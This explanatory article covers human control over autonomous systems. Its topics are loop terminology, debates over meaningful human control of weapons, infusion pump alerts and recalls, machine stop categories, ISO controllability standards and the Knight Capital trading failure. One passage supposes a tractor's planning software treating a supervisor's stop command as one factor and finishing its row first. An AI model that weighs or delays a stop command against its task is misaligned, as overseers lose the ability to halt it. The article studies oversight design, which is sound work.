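# What human control over autonomous systems requires in design, operation and assessment

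## What does it mean for people to control a system that acts on its own?

Human control over autonomous systems is the power of people to direct, correct and stop machines and programs that choose their own actions. These systems include driverless cars, some weapons, diagnostic software and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer). Governments have demanded such control in several fields. The European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. In 2012 the US Department of Defense directed that autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the department did not specify what level is appropriate. They also found that US road policy was moving away from requiring human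 control, because the Department of Transportation no longer assumes in its guidance that a driver is human.

### What makes a system autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Official definitions vary, and some would exclude most of these machines. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. Under the broader definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an unmanned system need only sense, plan and act by itself towards goals that an operator or another system has assigned. A driverless taxi that takes a passenger to the address she typed in is autonomous under the NIST definition but not under the ISO standard. The Bavarian research institute bidt,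 in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, objects that the ISO wording leaves unclear how a system's "own" goal relates to people's reasons for building it. bidt instead judges autonomy by the complexity of the task. Airbags and fire alarms also act without human control, but their makers could program the response in advance. Nobody can do that for every situation a driverless car might meet, so even its developers cannot always predict what it will do.

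*Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) defines autonomy more exactly, using a formula from earlier work by Castelfranchi and Falcone in which a system *x* is autonomous about a matter *μ* with respect to another party *y*. A drone that picks its own route to coordinates its operator entered is autonomous with respect to the operator about the route, but not about the destination. Freedom over means is called "executive autonomy", and freedom over ends "goal autonomy". On this account, even a "fully autonomous" weapon has at most executive autonomy, because people set its goals and decide to deploy it.

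Autonomy is also a matter of degree. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a scale from systems that a person operates entirely by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. A program that waits for someone to type in data has some independence if it then produces a result that nobody exactly specified. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, a machine's place on such a scale depends on how often it needs its operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how far it can respond to the decisions its mission calls for.

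A single grade for a whole machine can still mislead, because some of its functions may be more autonomous than others. Firlej and Taeihagh separate a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility functions. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers autonomously, and sometimes navigates autonomously, but a person picks the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets autonomously, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. A question about whether people control a weapon therefore needs to specify which functions it covers.

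### The feedback loop and the person's place in it

For engineers, control means a feedback loop with four steps, as in a household thermostat. Someone sets a goal, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the room temperature, say 18 °C. The device subtracts the measurement from the goal to get the error, 2 degrees. It then switches on the heating to correct the error, and the cycle repeats until the error is gone. A simple thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so the room overshoots a little. A proportional controller sets the heating power to a constant times the error, so the heat tapers off as the room warms. A boiler on a timer has no feedback loop because nothing measures the room, so it runs for the same length of time however warm the room is.

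A thermostat controls a room's temperature through a fast feedback loop, and a person who feels cold and turns up the dial runs a second, slower loop around it. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and human control over autonomous systems mostly takes this form. It works only if the person has information about what the machine is doing, an idea of what it should be doing, and a control that has an effect. Verdiesen and colleagues consider this engineering notion too mechanical to use alone, because it does not fit cases where a person must remain accountable for what an intelligent machine does.

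The common terms for a person's position come from the loop. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves, *on the loop* if the system acts by default and the person can only veto, and *out of the loop* if the person can do neither. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) objects that computer scientists and lawyers use these terms for very different arrangements, and proposes to define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces its decision by default but the person could possibly step in and prevent, change or override it. The paper applies this test to a well-known ten-step scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves; at level 6 it allows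 the human a limited time to veto. The scale presents this as one more increment of machine authority, but under the paper's definitions the person has moved from in the loop to on the loop.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm every lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver cannot intervene in the emergency braking as it happens, but can influence it beforehand if the car has a setting for how early it brakes.

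A person can be in or on the loop without being in control. Firlej and Taeihagh describe an imaginary weapon that selects its own target after a human has set the general terms, then gives that human a very short time to veto. The human is formally on the loop, but Firlej and Taeihagh ask under what conditions the human could actually use the veto. A person in the loop may have to click "approve" before each decision takes effect, but Baum and Laux argue that someone who does so without judging any of the decisions is not an overseer.

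### Capacity, exercise and assessment

Human control can lie in a system's design, operation or assessment. Designers create the *capacity to intervene*, which is the possibility for a person to stop, correct or redirect the system, whether or not anyone uses it. The *exercise of control* is what an operator, the person who supervises or uses the system, notices, decides and does while it is running. In *assessment*, a regulator, investigator or court evaluates the system and the human control over it, before or after use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the first two are needed together, because an overseer needs the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the causal influence to carry it out. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the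 means to do so.

A hospital infusion pump shows how these can differ. The pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein for hours at a rate that a nurse has programmed. It ranks near the bottom of any scale of autonomy, which makes it easy to understand. Many pumps sound an alarm for problems such as air in the tubing, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Infusion Pumps*. "Smart" pumps also check the programmed dose against the hospital's own library of limits. If the dose is outside a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse but lets her continue, whereas she cannot override a hard limit.

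Smart infusion pumps give staff a chance to reconsider, but staff rarely change anything. For *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) collected records of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about 33 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the safety software, and staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they were able to override. The researchers, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, do not treat this as proof of carelessness, because many alerts sound when a clinician is raising a dose for good reason. But the records show only that someone dismissed the alert and the infusion went on. They don't distinguish a nurse who weighed the warning and rejected it, and so exercised control, from one who pressed the key by habit and did not. The data therefore establish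 that staff could intervene, but give almost no evidence of how they used that ability.

The reverse also happens. In July 2025 the manufacturer ICU Medical warned hospitals of a software fault in its Plum Duo pump. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* describes how certain sequences of programming steps and alarms could make the pump's interface unresponsive. A nurse might notice the problem, decide correctly what to do and press the right key, but the pump would not respond. The advice was then to replace the pump and program the new one. Nobody had reported an injury.

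Assessment can be present even when the capacity to intervene is damaged. In an earlier case, in August 2020, Becton Dickinson recalled 264,746 pump modules in the United States because keys could stick or stop responding. The FDA's *Becton Dickinson CareFusion 303, Inc. Recalls Alaris™ System Pump Module* records 976 complaints, no reported injuries or deaths, and a place in the most serious class of recall. This assessment of the device was thorough, but it did not make the stuck keys work. Nurses were told to close the roller clamp on the tube in urgent cases, so they could still intervene, but with a part outside the pump. In other cases, assessment is missing. Earlier research that Souza and colleagues cite found that hospitals do not consistently analyse their pump data or act on them, so a ward may have sound pumps and attentive nurses while nobody checks either.

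### Nine blocks, one of them empty

Because control may be missing from any of three places, it helps to map them. Verdiesen and colleagues drew such a map for autonomous weapons. They worried about "accountability gaps", cases in which nobody can give a proper account of what a weapon did, and thought most writers looked too narrowly at one operator and one machine. Their framework is a grid of three layers and three phases. The technical layer is the machine, the socio-technical layer is the people working with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise those people.

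| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions set terms and decide who must answer to whom | *No mechanism found* | A body with the power to sanction demands an account |
| Socio-technical | Operators learn the system's limits and set control measures | Operators follow what the system does and supervise it | Operators inspect the system's behaviour and account for it |
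| Technical | The system receives the right input from its operators | A feedback mechanism compares output with goals | People can verify the output and the process behind it |

The researchers tested the grid by looking for the instruments that the Dutch military already uses with ordinary weapons. At the technical level, a "weapon control status" sets beforehand how much control applies to a weapon. Some guided missiles have a feedback loop in flight, but most weapons have none after launch. A battle damage assessment afterwards establishes what the weapon hit. At the level of people and machines, commanders work under rules of engagement and within a defined area. During a mission, a forward air controller can exercise different levels of control over the release of a weapon. After each use of a weapon, a report goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. At the level of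 institutions, the United Nations or NATO issues a mandate before the mission, and the Dutch parliament receives an evaluation afterwards.

The remaining block, top middle, is institutional oversight while the system is in use. Verdiesen and colleagues found no process in the academic literature to fill it. Without one, no outside body can see during the mission whether operators are supervising the system, so lapses go uncorrected. After the mission, those who must judge the operators' account have no independent record to check it against. The Dutch military does have a six-phase targeting process in this block, which runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. But the military conducts that process itself, no independent institution monitors it, and a military court can act only afterwards. Autonomy creates a second gap in the block directly below. If a weapon chooses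 its own means, its operators cannot control the particular actions it takes, and the during-deployment column contains little beyond the machine's own feedback loop.

How empty the governance block is depends partly on the period considered. Baum and Laux distinguish the period in which an organisation runs a system on particular cases from the much longer period in which the provider, the company that put it on the market, keeps it in service. The Plum Duo warning came after some infusions and before others. A regulator was therefore watching during the pump's years in service, but no outside institution was watching during a single infusion, or a single air strike. Gaube and colleagues come closer to filling the gap in the shorter period. They propose a layer of "compliance oversight", in which, for example, a hospital's compliance officer follows patient reports and can order the retraining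 of an AI system. But the officer would still work for the deploying organisation, the body that put the system to use, and so would lack the independence that Verdiesen and colleagues were looking for.

Identifying where people can have control does not establish how much control is enough. Advocates of "meaningful human control", who demand control substantial enough to be a basis for responsibility, disagree on whether anyone must be able to step in at all. There is also disagreement about whether judging a system afterwards is a form of control or only a comment on the system. Underlying both disputes is the more practical question of which of the three, capacity, exercise or assessment, human control depends on, and whether a strong one can make up for the lack of another.

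Hospital pumps give some reason to think that design can substitute for human vigilance. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* analyses records from one neonatal intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. Staff overrode 79% of the warnings that a dose exceeded the soft maximum. Hard limits still blocked 160 attempts to exceed the absolute maximum, some of them at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. These limits caught errors that staff had missed, but someone had to set them beforehand, and a dose well within them can still be wrong for a particular baby.

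## Can a system be under human control if nobody is able to intervene?

The answer depends on what control is. On one view, a person controls a system only while she can still change what it does. On another, people can control a system through how they build it and where they choose to use it, even if nobody can stop it once it is running. The dispute began over weapons, many of which cannot be recalled after launch.

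### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. A defence minister had just told parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to its supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and argued that such an attack could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that people always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" would rule nothing out if it meant only that.

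It demanded meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested and the likely effects of the attack. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

These requirements do not include the power to stop an attack that has begun. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to which Article 36's staff belonged, added it in 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack.

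Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, rejected ICRAC's standard as unrealistic. Nobody can call back a thrown rock, they argued, and commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. A definition that outlaws such weapons does not identify what is new about autonomy. They also pointed to at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. People set the rules for these systems, switch them on and can switch them off, but do not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of their own:

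1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

To show what "meaningful" excludes, they describe a person who sits in a room and, whenever a light bulb comes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

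The comparison with a thrown rock is limited because the thrower has already chosen the target and the rock cannot choose another. When a weapon selects its target after launch, that choice has yet to be made, so the long history of rocks and catapults does not show that people can do without a way to stop such a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre therefore have to rely on their third component, which requires operators to understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will do.

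As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase could now refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The difference matters for the missile defences, because a crew that can switch the system off controls it without deciding on each shot.

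### Two kinds of control and two weapons

Firlej and Taeihagh found two kinds of control in the US directive of 2012. *Control by design* takes place before the weapon is used, through legal review, testing and training meant to establish that people can trust it to behave reliably and predictably. "*Finger on the button*" control is a person's ability to end an engagement during the operation if something goes wrong. The directive called for both. In cases of "urgent military operational need", however, officials could waive the requirements for testing and for a person to be able to intervene, which left only the legal review.

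California allowed companies to run driverless cars with nobody inside if a remote operator could take over. The companies also had to build in the two-way communication link that the operator would need to do so.

To show why the distinction is hard to apply, Firlej and Taeihagh compare two weapons that pick their own targets. Nobody can override Weapon A. Weapon B is their imaginary weapon with the very short veto. In their example, Weapon B starts to engage targets beyond those initially selected while fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon that will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent. The operator may have to decide, within the short time for the veto, whether to let her weapon go on making mistakes or to stop it in the middle of a fight. They found no specific guidelines in the directive for such a decision.

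The US government has argued that a button may contribute little to human control. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, its delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if she approves its recommendations by reflex. The delegation added that judgment can also be implemented through automation. Article 36 (2015) likewise said that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. But the US delegation concludes that people can exercise their judgment earlier, when they design the weapon, whereas Article 36 wants more of it at the time of each attack. The example of reflexive approval does not settle this disagreement, because it shows that being able to act is not sufficient for control but leaves open whether it is necessary.

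### Control as response to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a system can be under human control even if nobody is able to intervene. They build on a theory of moral responsibility published in 1998 by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for what they do if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to follow it. Someone with agoraphobia who cannot go outside to help an injured person fails this condition, because the phobia prevents her from acting on a reason that she accepts. Second, the process must be the person's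 own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of it. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she is still responsible for the decision.

Neither condition requires that the person could have acted differently. Suppose a driver turns right because she wants to, not knowing that the car's steering would have forced it right anyway. She still guided the turn, even though she could not have gone left. Fischer and Ravizza consider alternative situations only to find out how the actual process would respond in them, and do not ask whether the person could have brought them about. A theory of control built on theirs therefore need not require that anyone be able to intervene.

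Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. The first condition then becomes *tracking*: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain what it means to respond with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *P* be the statement that children are present at a target. A method of finding out tracks *P* if two things are true:

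- If *P* were false, the method would not indicate *P*.
- If *P* were true, the method would indicate *P*.

Both statements cover situations that have not occurred, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave correct answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon has to track both the facts at the target and the reasons of the people who deploy it. If children at the target would give those people a reason to hold fire, the weapon must detect the children and hold fire.

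The second condition becomes *tracing*. At least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it. She can have this understanding well before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car, but she is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. The same person must understand both things. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

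Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argued that someone must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The scholar Roorda replied that commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time.

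They do not agree that current procedures are enough. A general would have to assess how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how easily an enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could deactivate it at once. They doubt that generals can do all this in practice. They also judged that the robots of 2018 could not track the difference between civilians and fighters on a confused battlefield. So their theory permits unstoppable weapons in principle, but in 2018 it ruled out most of the uses that worried the critics.

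People can improve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if planners give it a separate lane.

A system may have to respond to many reasons at once. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "proximity scale" on which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged these reasons by how directly they bear on the system's behaviour. "Proximal" reasons, such as a driver's intention to brake, are close to the action. Her plan to get home is further away, and the laws and values of her society are the most "distal". A car can respond to every touch of the pedals and still fail to track her plan to get home safely, for instance if it lets her take her hands off the wheel and then fails to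 detect a lorry. A car that could detect the lorry would be more automated but, on this view, also more under her control.

### Control as the power to make a difference

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who oversees a system can be relied on to reduce its risks. They propose four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
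- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would happen if she intervened.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions software could use the override to reject highly ranked applicants of colour.

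On their account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, they draw on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, but they apply it to the overseer rather than to the whole system, as the tracking condition does.

An overseer has no causal power if she can only watch, or if she has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. Nurses using the infusion pumps with frozen keys had a pseudo-option. Causal power does not always require being able to stop a system instantly. A factory robot may need a stop button, but with admissions software it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the fault. In both cases, she can still do something about the harm when she learns of it.

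Some evidence suggests that a lack of real options also affects how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These reported feelings do not show that the participants actually knew less, but they matter for tracing too, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that control can fail when commanders do not feel that a system's actions are their own.

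Sterz and colleagues accept that a split-second reaction can be a real decision, as when an overseer sees that a robot is about to injure a worker and slams the stop button. Unlike the person with the light bulb, she has recognised a danger and knows what the button will do about it.

### The two theories applied to the two weapons

Suppose a navy has found a stretch of sea to be free of civilian ships and sends Weapon A there. The weapon reliably recognises the enemy's warships, and the commander knows its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The tracking and tracing conditions may then both be satisfied, in which case Weapon A is under meaningful human control even though nobody can stop it. If the weapon could not tell a ferry from a warship, it would still be under control only as long as the navy could keep ferries out of the area.

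On Sterz and colleagues' account, anyone who watches Weapon A after launch is a mere observer and cannot oversee it effectively. Their conditions can also apply to people other than the overseer, and the commander had causal power when she decided whether to launch, but she lost it at launch. If a ferry enters the area an hour later, nobody meets the four conditions with respect to that danger.

Weapon B allows a veto, but under both theories the veto adds little human control. Sterz and colleagues note that an operator may have no causal power if an override is available only for a split second. Even with a few more seconds, she may not have time to find out whether the target is the right one. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how many seconds would be enough, because that depends on the situation.

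Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, Weapon B stops tracking its operator's reasons when it engages the wrong targets. Since they count the operator as part of the system, a veto she could reliably use would help to restore tracking, but one she has too little time to use does not. Tracing is also at risk, because the designers may know that nobody can react in time while the army tells the operator that stopping the weapon is her job.

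The theories largely agree about Weapon B but disagree about Weapon A, and the disagreement is about situations nobody foresaw. If designers and commanders could anticipate every situation, the ability to intervene would add nothing to their control. With autonomous systems they generally cannot, so a system that nobody can stop is under control only to the extent that its surroundings are predictable.

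### Objections to tracking and tracing

One objection is that the theory does not establish whose reasons count, since tracking requires only that the reasons be human. A system may ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. They reply that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good, and that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant because they disagree about values.

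The proximity scale helps to state such disagreements, but it does not resolve them. If a driver wants to speed and the law forbids it, a car that always gives priority to distal reasons will stay within the limit, and one that gives priority to proximal reasons will exceed it. Both cars are under human control, but different people control them. A claim that a system is under human control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose control.

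Tracking is also hard to measure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to be demonstrable, and suggest setting a threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose. But tracking concerns situations that have not happened, and tests can only sample these. The wolf program would have passed any test in which all the wolves stood in snow. Firlej and Taeihagh add that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning during use.

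Researchers have made more progress with tracing than with tracking. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The nine principles he proposed in 2025 for putting the theory into practice include both conditions, but he concedes that tracking is harder to capture. Someone still has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

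A third objection is that tracing requires too little. One person "in the position to understand" the system is enough, and she might be a designer who left the company years ago. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing is meant to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, not just someone to blame. However, their definition mentions only understanding, not ability or motivation to intervene.

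Calvert's version closes part of this gap. His tracing principle calls for people who are knowledgeable and capable and have "the ability to act", which comes close to causal power. He also adds a principle of redundancy, which he notes the theory did not previously include. It calls for built-in safeguards, such as a remote supervisor who can step in when the user fails. Another of his principles, "distal updating", has designers and regulators correct a system after evaluating it. This lets people intervene only in what the system does next, so it would not save the ferry.

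Calvert's broad approach makes it harder to say that a system lacks human control. The engineer Cummings argues that people make too many mistakes with automation for human control to be adequate, and that authorities should instead certify machines that outperform humans. Calvert replies that certification is itself part of meaningful human control, because the certifier is a person with a role in the chain. But if a certificate issued years earlier counts as control, Weapon A could be under some human control as soon as an official approves its design. The theory then depends heavily on its tracking condition, which nobody yet knows how to measure, to exclude any system.

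In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive people's duties from the laws of war, the need for someone to be responsible, and human dignity. As Calvert summarises their work, they propose rules of the form "if the weapon has this mission, in this place, and works in this way, then a person must exercise this kind of control", rather than a single answer for all weapons. The three policies to choose from are "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the weapon to set limits; "supervised autonomy", in which people monitor it throughout and intervene when necessary; and "denied autonomy", in which a person controls every critical event. Weapon A could qualify only for boxed autonomy. Weapon B appears to qualify for supervised autonomy, but it does so only if its operator has time to use the veto.

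## What must designers build so that someone can intervene?

The operator of Weapon B cannot use her veto in time, and the nurses whose pump had an unresponsive interface could press a key without any effect. For people to be able to intervene, designers must provide a display of what the system is doing and is about to do, a command that overrides the system's own goal, a path for that command that avoids the failing part, and a safe state for the system to enter. They must also make the whole sequence fast enough to finish before the harm occurs.

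### Display, command, path and safe state

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) sets requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery", such as a driverless tractor that ploughs a field while a "supervisor" watches over it from an office. The tractor must send the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require her to step in. It must not be able to run when this supervisory function is off. Where relevant, machines that adapt their own behaviour must also communicate what they are going to do and why. Without this information, the supervisor might not realise that the tractor is going to leave the field until it has done so.

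A display is a weak basis for control if it is the operator's only source of information. The engineer John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), warns that control may then be illusory, because the person will click "OK" to whatever the system proposes. A judge who receives a recommended prison sentence can check it against case law. The tractor's supervisor needs a comparable check, such as a separate camera on the field.

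A stop command must take priority over the system's task. Under the regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Suppose the tractor's software chose its actions by how much land they got ploughed. Stopping would then count as a loss, and if the software treated the supervisor's request as only one factor in its choice, it might finish the row first. Designers can avoid this by making the stop command act directly on the brakes or the power supply, so that the planning software cannot override it.

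The command also needs a path that still works when other parts have failed. Where safety requires it, self-propelled machines with a driver must have an emergency brake with a "fully independent" control, for use if the main brake fails or loses power. Because a failed radio link could leave a machine running unsupervised, remote-controlled machines must stop by themselves if they do not receive a confirming signal within a specified time.

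Finally, the system needs somewhere safe to go. A tractor stopped on a railway crossing is still in danger, so the regulation lets the supervisor move the machine to a safe position as well as stop it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Stopping is itself more complicated than switching off. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines by what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine:

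- **Category 0:** the control system cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest without further control.
- **Category 1:** the power stays on while the machine slows down under control, and goes off once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the machine stops under control and the power stays on.

The right stop category depends on the danger. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives the example of a cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. Cutting the power at once would leave the sheet under tension and might break it, so the mill needs a category 1 stop, which lowers the tension first. The article recommends category 0 for a fire. Category 2 suits a routine pause, but *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says it may not be used as a shutdown in the event of danger. The motors still have power, so a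 further fault could set them moving again.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must start the emergency stop, which must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. It must not disable other protection, such as the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset alone must not restart it.

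Another rule, especially important for human control, is that a person must be able to decide to press the stop button without considering the effects. The designer has to consider them beforehand, choose the stop category and make sure that stopping adds no new hazard. A factory worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine can then act immediately. The veto given to the operator of Weapon B does not meet this rule, because she has to weigh the effects before she uses it.

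ISO nevertheless does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. It also does not require one on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

### Controllability in AI systems

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), applies similar ideas to AI. It describes controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in a system's functioning. To be controllable, a system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions and change its state as a result. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down.

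In this specification, a safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe. This rule is hard to meet with deep learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, because designers cannot determine all the program's possible outputs in advance and may never have identified some of its states. They therefore need a way to bring the system to a safe state even when nobody knows what has gone wrong.

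A system can fail to do what it should without entering an unsafe state. ISO's example is a program that wrongly predicts that a loan applicant will not repay, and so blocks the loan. The applicant might not agree that this outcome is safe, so someone has to decide whose unwanted consequences count as unsafe.

Under the specification, organisations should also consider the cost of control, which includes time, energy and side effects, some of them irreversible. If someone stops an AI agent halfway through moving a company's files, half may be in the old place and half in the new. Control is effective only if it works as intended, its side effects are acceptable, and the controller uses the correct "span of control", the set of switches or functions that fits the purpose.

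The controller may be a person or "another external agent", so a second program that shuts down the first could satisfy both conditions with no person involved. ISO calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is a weaker claim than saying a controllable system is under human control.

### The time condition

Even a well-built stop function is useless if it works too late. A person can prevent a harm only if

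*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + the system's response time < time until harm*

where the time until harm starts at the first sign of trouble that the person could notice.

Suppose an AI agent displays its plan to e-mail customers a faulty price list 60 seconds before sending it. The supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice the plan, 20 to read it and decide, and 5 to click "cancel", and the system needs 10 to process the cancellation. The total is 65 seconds, so the e-mails go out. A sound that drew her attention 10 seconds sooner, or a rule that the agent must wait two minutes, would have given her enough time to stop them.

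Designers can influence every part of this sum. Alerts shorten the time to notice, the ISO rule on emergency stops shortens the time to decide, and buttons within reach shorten the time to act. Designers have less influence over the person, who may need several seconds to take over a task she has only been watching. McDermid adds that she needs knowledge and skill as well as time, and that skills fade when people rarely use them.

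Some harms grow gradually. The time available to intervene is then the time until the harm exceeds what the organisation can bear, and every second of delay adds to the harm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million after its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

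Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the markets at high speed without a person approving each one. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

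In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it.

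From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before it did harm. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

After the market opened, the eighth server continuously sent child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Senior staff noticed the problem quickly because large positions built up in an internal account as soon as trading began, but they were slow to decide and act. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held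 positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each came from.

The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started on those servers too. In TS 8200's terms, they had used the wrong span of control. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison might have led the technicians to the eighth server. They also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

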